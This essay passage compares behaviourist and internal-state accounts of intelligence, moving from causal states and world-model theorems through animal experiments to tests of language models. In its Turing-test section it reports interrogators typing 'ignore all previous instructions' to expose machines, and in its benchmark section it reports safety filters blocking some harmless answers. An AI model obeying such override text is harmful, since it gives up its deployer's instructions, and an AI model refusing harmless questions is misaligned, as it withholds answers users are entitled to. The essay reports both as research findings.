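If a system behaves partly at random, the same continuation can have different results after the same history. We can still group histories by comparing the probabilities of those results. Suppose a lamp shows red or green every second. After red it always shows green, and after green it is equally likely to show either. The probabilities of future colors then depend only on the last color shown, so histories fall into two groups, those that end in red and those that end in green.

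James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced such groups in 1989 and called them causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that no smaller set of states predicts a process equally well, and that the smallest set is unique. A related method, the predictive state representation, describes a state by the predictions themselves. For the lamp, one number is enough, the probability that the next colour will be red, which is 0 after red and 0.5 after green. We can calculate the probability of any longer sequence from this number.

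Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) connect these ideas in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* and point out that a machine with only a few hidden states can have infinitely many causal states. This can happen when the hidden state changes at random in a way that the machine's outputs don't reveal. An observer then has to track the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values. In such cases, causal states describe what an observer has to remember to predict the machine, which may be much more than the machine itself stores.

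### When a machine makes its choice

Even a complete list of the sequences of actions a system can perform may leave something out. Computer scientists often illustrate this with two vending machines that sell tea and coffee. In the open machine, both buttons work after a customer puts in a coin. In the locking machine, the coin locks one button at random.

Both machines allow the same two sequences of actions, a coin followed by tea and a coin followed by coffee. But the open machine lets the customer choose the drink after inserting the coin, while the locking machine selects one when the coin goes in. A customer who wants tea therefore always gets it from the open machine, but half of such customers find that the tea button on the locking machine doesn't work.

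Computer scientists capture the difference with a stricter comparison called bisimulation. Two states match only if, for each step available in either one, the other can take the same step and reach a matching state. Suppose the locking machine has just locked its coffee button. The only state of the open machine that could match is the one after a coin, but the coffee button works in that state. So the machines don't match, although they allow the same sequences. According to *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*, people usually credit David Park with the idea, but automata theorists already had a similar one in the 1960s.

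A behaviourist can answer that pressing a dead button is also an input, and that getting nothing is the response. The two machines would then behave differently.

That answer doesn't work for every pair. Suppose two other machines each have a single button and serve tea or coffee with equal probability. The early machine picks the drink when the customer inserts a coin, and the late machine picks it when the customer presses the button. Neither ever refuses anything, and each sequence of actions has the same probability in both, but they still don't match under bisimulation. To tell them apart from outside, an experimenter would have to copy a machine just after inserting the coin and press the button on every copy. Copies of the early machine would all serve the same drink, while copies of the late machine would serve a mixture of tea and coffee.

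Someone who has already decided what to order and someone who decides when the waiter arrives can say the same words. Their internal states differ before the waiter arrives, but that difference need not appear in any sequence of their actions.

### World models in agents that reach many goals

Some theorems use an agent's behaviour to show what information it must have about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each result is for each action in each situation. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

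Their proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its probabilities stay the same, and an agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent can observe the environment's state fully, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest series.
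- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *d* times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80 per cent and *d* is 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

The rule that links histories and goals to actions is the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues recover the model by putting a series of either-or goals to the policy. Imagine a robot in a building with a sticky door, which opens with probability *P* whenever the robot pushes it. We give the robot this goal:

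*Either start by pressing the left button, and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes; or start by pressing the right button, and then have it open more than k times in 50 pushes.*

If *k* is 0, the robot should press the right button, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. If *k* is 50, it should press the left button, because the door can't open more than 50 times. The robot's choice has to switch somewhere in between. If *P* is 0.5, a robot with the best possible policy switches when *k* reaches 25, and dividing 25 by 50 gives *P*. If *P* is 0.3, it switches at 15. So we can learn how often the door opens by watching which button the robot presses first as *k* changes.

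A less than perfect robot might switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is never more than

*√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − d))).*

Each push takes two subgoals, reaching the door to push it and getting the right result, and the first button press adds one more. Fifty pushes therefore make a goal of depth 101. With *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the limit is

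√(0.5 ÷ (100 × 0.9)) = √0.00556 ≈ 0.075.

So the estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575. The actual error here is smaller, because a robot with *d* = 0.1 may choose the less likely option only if that option is at least 90 per cent as likely as the other. If we see the robot switch at exactly 25, this requirement alone puts *P* between about 0.485 and 0.515.

The guarantee improves with depth, even for agents that usually fail. For *P* = 0.5, it works out as follows:

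| Depth of goals | Largest error if *d* = 0.1 | Largest error if *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opens only once in a hundred pushes, then with *n* = 101 and *d* = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the 0.01 probability that it opens. The agent could treat the door as permanently stuck and still meet the conditions of the theorem.

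Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. At a depth setting of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's actions, but because these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, it doesn't show that agents built without one also develop one.

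In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem famous for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that its proof would count a device as a model even if it did the same thing in every situation. Their own theorem has a stronger conclusion, because the recovered probabilities must match the real environment.

### Agents that need no model

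The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. To get the best immediate result, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce it, but not how likely. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door. An agent that always presses the left one chooses optimally whether each button's chance of working is 0.01 or 0.99, so we can learn nothing about that probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover any information about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's policy alone.

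Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent still needs a model of its surroundings even if it can't see them clearly or acts partly at random. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem holds as long as *d* is below 0.5. The limit is 0.5 because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing.

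The result about poor visibility is stranger, because it holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it 50 times. Finding its way there sensibly wouldn't make it more likely to succeed. It only needs to know how often the door opens, so that it can press the right button at the start. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

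Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens. If we state them in terms of what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to it, the agent can do as well as possible without any information about the door. He also suggests that the result might fail if the agent lost credit for taking too long. The theorem therefore requires information about probabilities, but its proof doesn't require the agent to be good at navigating.

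*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether real agents could meet the original conditions at great depth. It proves that if an agent chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone, and is not perfect, no value of *d* below 1 holds for it at every depth, because it will always fall short on some sufficiently deep goal.

This is a serious limitation because small failures can multiply. Suppose each subgoal reduces an agent's chance of success, relative to the best possible, by 5 per cent. Then 1 − *d* is 0.95^*n*. For *P* = 0.5, the error limit falls to about 0.27 at a depth of 20 and then rises again, so asking this agent about ever deeper goals would never guarantee an accurate model.

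Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's information using goals that each depend on a single probability. If the agent does well enough on those goals, their limit on the error is often tighter. With the numbers from the door example, the limit is about 0.037 instead of 0.075. But their procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so someone has to measure that probability independently.

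Poor performance is also ambiguous. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can invent a world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A robot that keeps taking a blocked corridor would do well in a building where the corridor was clear. We can't tell from its failures alone whether it has the wrong information about the corridor or has the right information and plans badly.

### Information without thinking

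The theorem applies to any device with the right policy, however it works. For the sticky door, the robot could use a table with 51 lines, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 50. Lines 0 to 24 contain "right", and lines 25 to 50 contain "left". The robot presses the button listed for *k* and then wanders at random. Cifuentes's argument shows that no robot could do better at these goals. We can read off from the table that the door opens about half the time, so the table contains a small piece of a world model, but hardly anyone would say that the robot thinks.

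A table covering every goal would be too large to build. By a formula in Cifuentes's paper, a world with two states and two actions has about 2^(2^20) goals of depth five, a number with more than 300,000 digits. As with a long conversation, a real agent that succeeds at a wide range of deep goals can't be looking up each answer separately. But the theorem doesn't limit storage, so a table of impossible size would satisfy it as well as a thinking agent would.

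Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or settle what the agent knows. Tree rings similarly carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information. Richens and colleagues also write that a capable agent must have learned its model, but they don't prove this. The policy would be the same if a programmer had written the 51 lines or if they had come about by accident.

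A robot that did use the information might store the single number 0.5 and calculate its choice from that number whenever it receives a goal. Like the belief about Herb in McDermott's program, the number would contribute to many choices, whereas each line of the table gives only one. But this robot and the one with the table have the same policy, so the theorem attributes the same model to both.

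## Experiments on rats, wasps and speech

A robot that looks up every action in a table doesn't need a plan. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that animals and people didn't need one either. They held that a skilled action is a chain, built up by rewards, in which each response produces the stimulus for the next.

Suppose a rat turns left at the first junction of a maze, sees a second junction, turns right there and finds food. The food strengthens the connection between seeing the second junction and turning right. Since the second junction now regularly comes before food, seeing it becomes rewarding too, and this strengthens the left turn that led to it. A long chain can grow backwards from the food in this way without the rat knowing where the food is. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), supporters of such theories liked to compare the animal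 to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones.

This is a hypothesis about what causes skilled behaviour, whereas behaviourism about intelligence is a claim about what intelligence is. Someone could accept either without the other. But if all skilled behaviour worked like this, the same simple process would produce both clever and stupid actions, and there would be little reason to think that intelligence depended on a system's internal states.

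### Problem solving without a plan

Skinner trained rats and pigeons by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that speech and other advanced human behaviour developed in the same way. Reward less easily explains how someone solves a new problem, because nobody has yet rewarded her for the right answer.

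Skinner (1984), in *An operant analysis of problem solving*, argues that behaviour which solves a problem changes another part of the solver's own behaviour, and grows stronger when it does so. For example, someone searching a house for her keys might leave the door open in each room she has checked. The sight of an open door then stops her from searching that room again, and if this helps, she will leave doors open the next time she searches. Words can work the same way, as when a child prompts his own next step by muttering "carry the one". Skinner extends the idea to maxims, laws and scientific theories, which let people benefit from experience they never had themselves.

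This makes the chain hypothesis much more plausible for human beings, because the links can include making notes, asking questions and talking to oneself.

Skinner also thinks that behaviour shaped directly by its results is never exactly like behaviour that follows a rule. For example, one baker takes the bread out when it looks ready, after years of burning loaves, while another follows a recipe and takes it out after forty minutes. A supporter of psychologism would look for the difference in the bakers' internal processes, while Skinner looks for it in their surroundings and pasts. He doesn't deny that inner processes exist, but objects that "they are not relevant" to predicting and controlling behaviour (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

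### Rats that explored without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. During the first ten days, the two groups without food improved a little but made more errors than the first group. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that the third group was doing as well as the first by day 12. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learnt the layout earlier but hadn't used what they knew until they had a reason to.

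If rewards build the chain, a single reward had as much effect as eleven. A rat that is new to a maze doesn't run it expertly on the second day because it found food on the first. So ten days of wandering must have changed the third group in a way that hardly showed in their running. By Myhill and Nerode's rule, a rat that has explored the maze and a new rat are in different states, because the same later events, finding food and then running the maze again, have different results.

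A behaviourist can reply that the rats did receive a reward, though a less obvious one. Perhaps they liked being out of the maze, so reaching the end and going back to their cages strengthened the correct turns. This would explain why the rats without food improved at all, but not why they ran so much worse than the others until day 11 and then caught up at once. To explain that, the behaviourist also has to distinguish the strength of a habit from the rat's motivation to act on it.

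Clark Hull, Tolman's main opponent, had a theory that could accommodate such a distinction. According to Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Hull held that the probability of a response depends on both habit strength and drive, such as hunger. A follower of Hull could add the attraction of the food as a third factor and say that the explorers had strong habits but little reason to act on them. This account preserves the role of reward, but it requires accepting that a rat can have a strong habit that barely affects what it does. Habit strength is then an internal state, though a much simpler one than knowledge of a layout.

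### The same turn or the same place

A rat that always turns left to reach its food may have learnt to turn left or to go to the place where the food is. In 1946 Tolman's laboratory compared the two kinds of learning in a cross-shaped maze. The rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. In one task, the food was always in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the other task, the researchers moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. Goodman reports that the rats learnt to go to a place much faster than to make a turn.

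Other laboratories got different results. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes a 1957 review in which Restle explained much of the disagreement by what the rats could see. The rats tended to learn places when there were many landmarks around the maze and turns when there were few.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, used a version of the maze in which either kind of learning would succeed during training. They trained rats for 14 days, four runs a day, always from the same start and with food always in the same arm. For example, if the rats started in the south and the food was in the west, they had to turn left. On days 8 and 16, the researchers started each rat from the north. A rat that returned to the place where it had found food would turn right, while one that repeated its usual left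 turn would end up in the east.

Three minutes before each test, the researchers injected either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus on both sides of the brain. Some rats received salt water, and others received lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily stops nerve cells from working.

| Injection | Test on day 8 | Test on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Same place | Same turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Same turn |
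| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Same place | Same place |

The rats given salt water navigated by place after one week of training and by repeating the same turn after two. Someone who saw only the training runs could have missed the change, because a rat that goes west and a rat that turns left take the same path from the south. Switching off the hippocampus on day 8 left the rats with no preference, so they don't seem to have formed a habit of turning left yet. By day 16 they had formed one, and it didn't depend on the hippocampus.

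The rats whose caudate nucleus was anaesthetised on day 16 went to the right place, although rats normally repeated the turn by then. The anaesthetic can't have taught them where the food was, so they must have remembered the place all along, while the habit controlled what they did.

In a further experiment in 1999, Packard injected some rats with glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, after early training sessions. Rats that received it in the hippocampus still went by place on day 16. Those that received it in the caudate nucleus were already repeating the turn on day 8. Packard concludes that the old dispute was partly misguided, because rats learn in both ways and use a different part of the brain for each.

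On day 16, a rat that had learnt only the turn might make the same choice as a normal rat from every starting arm, but the two would behave differently if someone switched off the caudate nucleus. In Block's terms, the normal rat still has a capacity to find the place, though it has no disposition to go there.

These results rule out the idea that rats learn only a chain of turns, but they don't show that the rats work out routes, as the robot with the map did when it met a blocked corridor. A rat could pass the test for place learning by approaching a certain window, which could itself be a trained response. Shortcuts are better evidence of a map. Goodman reports that rats in Tolman's laboratory also took new routes that no earlier reward could have strengthened.

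### Fast fingers and slips of the tongue

Karl Lashley, who studied the brain and behaviour, criticised chains on different grounds in 1951. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains one of his arguments, that movements in typing or playing an instrument often follow one another too quickly for feedback from one to trigger the next. Someone who types 120 words a minute, at five keystrokes a word, has a tenth of a second for each keystroke. People usually take longer than that to react to a touch.

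A defender of the chain theory could answer that the signal doesn't have to come back from the fingers. The brain's command for one keystroke might directly trigger the command for the next. That would be fast enough, but the chain would then run inside the brain, where nobody watching the typist could record it.

Slips of the tongue are harder to explain as a chain. Someone who means to say "a pack of lies" may say "a lack of pies". The *l* comes out two words early, before any of the sounds that would have led up to it in a chain, so the speaker must have had "lies" ready in some form when she began the phrase. Both of the swapped sounds begin words, as we would expect if she chose the words first and filled in their sounds afterwards.

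Simple chains also can't explain how we put the same elements in different orders. After typing *e* and *a*, a typist may type *t*, *r* or *s* next, depending on the word she has in mind.

Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007), in *The problem of serial order in behavior*, describe Lashley's alternative, that hierarchical central plans usually control such sequences. A plan for a sentence might contain phrases, which contain words, which contain sounds. *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995) argues that later research on sequences, especially in language, supports Lashley. It describes computer models in which several responses are active at once and compete to be produced first. A slip like "a lack of pies" for "a pack of lies" could occur if the wrong sound is produced first.

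Lashley's arguments apply best to fast, well-practised sequences. They are weaker against Skinner's account of the woman looking for her keys, because she has time to see each open door before she decides where to go next.

### Chomsky's review of Skinner

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain what people say in terms of their present surroundings and past rewards. Noam Chomsky replied in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), which he reissued with a new preface in 1967. Chomsky thought that Skinner's account was the most careful of its kind, and that its failure therefore counted against the whole approach.

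In Skinner's experiments, the stimulus and the response are easy to identify. A light flashes and the rat presses a bar. Chomsky argues that psychologists face a dilemma when they use these words outside the laboratory. If a stimulus is any physical event that affects a person, nobody has shown that stimuli determine what people say. Someone who sees a loaf of bread may say "That's burnt", "Who's been shopping?" or "I must phone my mother." But if an event counts as a stimulus only when a law connects it to a response, behaviour follows laws by definition, and most of what people do no longer counts as behaviour.

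If we say that the dark crust was the stimulus for the first remark about the loaf, and something about its shape the stimulus for the last, we are choosing each stimulus after hearing the remark, so it couldn't have helped us predict what the person would say. Chomsky concludes that Skinner's terms cover almost nothing about language if we take them literally, and are no more scientific than traditional descriptions of it if we take them loosely.

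Chomsky also doubts that results from rats and pigeons extend to speech as easily as Skinner supposed. If the basic processes behind language were the same in every species, it would be very odd that only human beings have it. He thinks predicting a complex organism's behavior requires knowing its internal structure, which is partly inborn.

However, Chomsky does not object to studying inputs and outputs. He writes that without direct evidence from the brain, psychologists have only these from which to infer what is inside. He disagrees with Skinner about how complicated the relation is between a speaker's past inputs and present responses, and about how much the speaker contributes to it. His review is therefore a strong objection to Skinner's psychology but not to behaviourism about intelligence, because the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks is a behavioural capacity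 however complicated it is.

### The wasp and the cricket

The behaviour of a digger wasp seems to show that a mere chain of actions can look intelligent. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in, comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In a version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

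*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps eventually dragged the cricket straight in, the first after two or three trials. At a third site, the wasps kept repeating themselves. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham moved a wasp's grasshopper on three days. The wasp dragged it straight in after about four repetitions on the first two days and after seven on the last. Wooldridge's probable source mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

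Later researchers also got mixed results. Gerard Baerends, who worked with a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, saw up to twenty repetitions before the wasps changed their routine. Walter Teschner found no more than three or four in another species. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 *Sphex* wasps and moved the prey up to fifteen times. Twelve went through the routine every time, and ten broke out of it. Five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

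The repetition may also be less stupid than it looks. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they can't skip it without learning another way to turn. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly useful, since prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Repeating a whole routine after an interruption can be sensible for people too, as when a pilot returns to the gate and goes through the full checklist again.

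A simple chain also can't easily explain how Baerends's wasps supplied their nests. Each wasp looked after several nests at once and visited each one before bringing it more food. Baerends changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that what a wasp found on this visit affected how many caterpillars she brought later that day, and even the next day. So she must have retained some information about each nest while she was away hunting.

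Even if every wasp had repeated her routine for ever, the story wouldn't have shown that intelligence depends on internal processes. A behaviourist can call a wasp unintelligent simply because she can't change her routine when someone moves the cricket. She resembles Ryle's drilled recruits, whose habits serve them well until circumstances change. Block's lookup-table machine is a much harder case for the behaviourist because nothing in its behaviour shows a lack of intelligence.

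### What behaviourists can accept

John B. Watson, who gave behaviourism its name, tried to explain thinking as a covert response, speculating that people think by talking silently to themselves with tiny movements of the vocal tract. The completely paralysed man who spelled out a request for goulash soup is strong evidence against this, because he composed sentences without any muscle he could reliably use. A behaviourist could reply that the covert responses take place in the brain, but an observer can't see those, so "covert response" would just be another name for an internal process.

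Skinner was willing to call inner processes behaviour, and argued that they need explaining at least as much as the outward behaviour they are supposed to explain. That may be true, but they can still explain outward behaviour, just as a fever can explain why someone is sweating even though the fever also needs an explanation.

A better reply for behaviourists about intelligence is that all these experiments revealed internal differences through further behaviour. Tolman and Honzik counted errors after the food appeared, Packard and McGaugh watched which arm a rat entered, and Lashley's evidence came from keystrokes and slips. Since behaviour includes what an animal would do if its inputs were different, the rats that had explored the maze already differed in behaviour from new rats before anyone put food in it. Tolman himself called his theory "purposive behaviorism", although *Re-charting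 Tolman's cognitive maps* describes the usual story that he broke with behaviourism in 1948 because of results it couldn't explain.

Supporters of psychologism have to concede that these experiments do not refute the behavioural definition of intelligence. A refutation would require two systems with the same capacities, only one of which is intelligent, and none of the experiments provides such a pair. The experiments show that internal states help to produce skilled behaviour, which a behaviourist can accept without agreeing that intelligence consists in those states.

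But behaviourists can no longer hope to describe an animal's dispositions by a short list of stimuli and rewards. A record of training runs and lidocaine injections wouldn't explain why switching off one brain region brings back the use of a memory while switching off another blocks it. Skinner might say that we can still predict a rat's choice from its history, since rats tend to go by place after 28 training runs and by turn after 56, and he could count the injections as part of that history. But past training can affect what a rat does today only through what it has left inside the rat.

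The lidocaine results also make it harder to separate what an animal can do from how it does it. A mechanical rat could choose its turns from a table, and its makers could easily store the right choice for every starting arm and amount of training. To match real rats' capacities under lidocaine as well, they would have to build it so that disabling one part left it going to the right place and disabling another left it repeating a turn. It would then share some of a rat's internal organisation as well as its behaviour, though it still wouldn't have to think.

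## Tests of AI systems from outside and from inside

AI systems are easier to study than rats. Researchers can put the same question to identical copies of a program, whereas they cannot return a rat to the state it was in before its first run through a maze. They can also read or change the program's internal states while it works. Most of this research concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of writing to predict how a text continues.

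### Passing for human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-party Turing test, which two language models passed. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 paid online volunteers, who took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned.

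Some of the machines received little more than an instruction to seem human and some background information, such as recent news. Others also received a persona, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Weizenbaum's ELIZA took part as a baseline. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports how often interrogators picked each machine as the human:

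| Machine | Students | Online volunteers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the person. A test with too few games or careless interrogators could give that result for any machine. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to guard against this. Interrogators reliably told it from the person, so they were evidently able to recognise a poor imitation.

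Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, when they would have picked it in about half if they had been unable to tell it from a person. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would therefore have been right 73 per cent of the time. The machine's replies did differ from people's, but interrogators took the difference as a sign of humanity.

The persona is part of the machine's input, so both GPT-4.5 results come from the same system with the same abilities. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, although both can write programs and explain jokes, and ELIZA can do little more than swap pronouns. A score that rates GPT-4o about the same as ELIZA doesn't measure how much a system can do. Benjamin Bergen draws a similar conclusion about the test in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying, "Increasingly,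 it's measuring humanlikeness."

The interrogators' questions help explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they cited most often concerned linguistic style, such as a typing mistake. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a command like "ignore all previous instructions". Few questioned a witness as closely as Turing's examiner questioned the author of the sonnet.

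More time didn't help the interrogators much. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with nearly three times as many messages. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but might not be able to work out how to do so, since researchers had to write the persona for them. A Finnish experiment counts against this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description as the human players and had it write its own instructions. They expected it to fail, because Finnish texts are relatively scarce and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Judges made 17 correct final choices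 and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in three games. Those who relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

However, judges who are right two-thirds of the time on average could have produced a result like this in only 36 games. If passing means that the judges' success rate doesn't differ significantly from chance, a smaller test is easier to pass.

Speech is harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the most convincing English-speaking system to be human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers. But sounding artificial isn't a failure of thought, and it wouldn't have counted against a machine in Turing's game, which used typewritten answers.

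### Right once and right every time

A test can also score answers on whether they are correct rather than on how human they sound. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

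The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked a model each question six times. They used the results to estimate how often the model would get at least one answer right in 16 attempts, four at each variant, and how often it would get all 16 right.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
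| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. A system can therefore give a correct answer sometimes without giving it reliably. Anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly has to decide how often a system must succeed to count as having that capacity.

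Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the leading models fail these questions, it is rarely because they lack the underlying capability. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. One right answer in 16 doesn't show that a model can solve all four variants, and it might be a lucky guess. GPT-6.2 Astra's results also suggest that its mistakes aren't just occasional lapses. If each attempt had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of success, it would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did so 92.4 per cent of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions. It got 97.9 per cent of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 per cent right every time, so it got nearly all the rest wrong on all four tries.

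Models from different companies often fail the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three variants in only 11 of 324. They seem to lack something that this variant requires and the others don't. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

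People might not do well by this standard either. Four people answered each group's original question, and 90.8 per cent of their answers to the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept were correct. Someone with an independent 90.8 per cent chance of success on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test anyone repeatedly. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right. The results are therefore a good guide to where models are weak, but not to how often they fail at everyday questions.

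Safety filters caused some failures that had nothing to do with what a model could work out. They blocked 1.6 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's responses, although the questions were harmless. If Kelly and colleagues had counted those responses as correct, the model's consistency score would have risen from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. Like the paralysed mathematician, a model behind a filter may have a capacity without the disposition to show it.

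### Errors that people make and errors that they don't

People and models do badly on different questions. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People were good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models did badly. Mistakes about what was in an image made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. The models often missed partly hidden objects, such as a key in a bunch.

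This pattern makes it unlikely that the models answer the questions the way people do, but Block's Martians also think differently from us. A weakness in vision also need not be a weakness in thought. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, make the same point by comparing a well-known failure of earlier language models to a limitation of perception. Those models often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they received the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and had no direct access to its letters.

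In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model gave the textbook solution to a familiar riddle whose wording had changed, or accepted a false premise. This looks much more like repeating a stored reply. But three of the four people whom Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened also answered with the name of a real treaty. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. They can reason well about the story, but the question is so familiar that they give the usual answer before doing so.

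So an error like this shows that a system used a shortcut on that occasion. To find out whether it can answer without the shortcut, a tester has to vary the question and see whether the system ever takes account of the change.

### Directions from an impossible map

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between the endpoints of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks had no map and had to learn from sequences such as "east, north, north" how a journey could continue among 4,580 intersections.

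They did extremely well by the usual measure. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

Vafa and colleagues then applied Myhill and Nerode's rule for when two histories lead to the same state. If one journey reaches a corner by going north then east, and another by going east then north, a network that tracks its position should accept the same further turns after both. The networks often failed this test, and also failed to distinguish between journeys that had ended at different corners. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

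The tests that revealed the networks' failings used only their outputs. Examining their internal states had made the networks look better, because those states appeared to encode the car's current location. A behaviourist can say that the networks never had the capacity to find their way around Manhattan, and that the first tests were too easy to show this. The networks resemble the robot that delivered the post perfectly until someone blocked a corridor.

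Their failure is also compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models, because an agent that can't cope with detours doesn't achieve the wide range of goals that the theorem requires.

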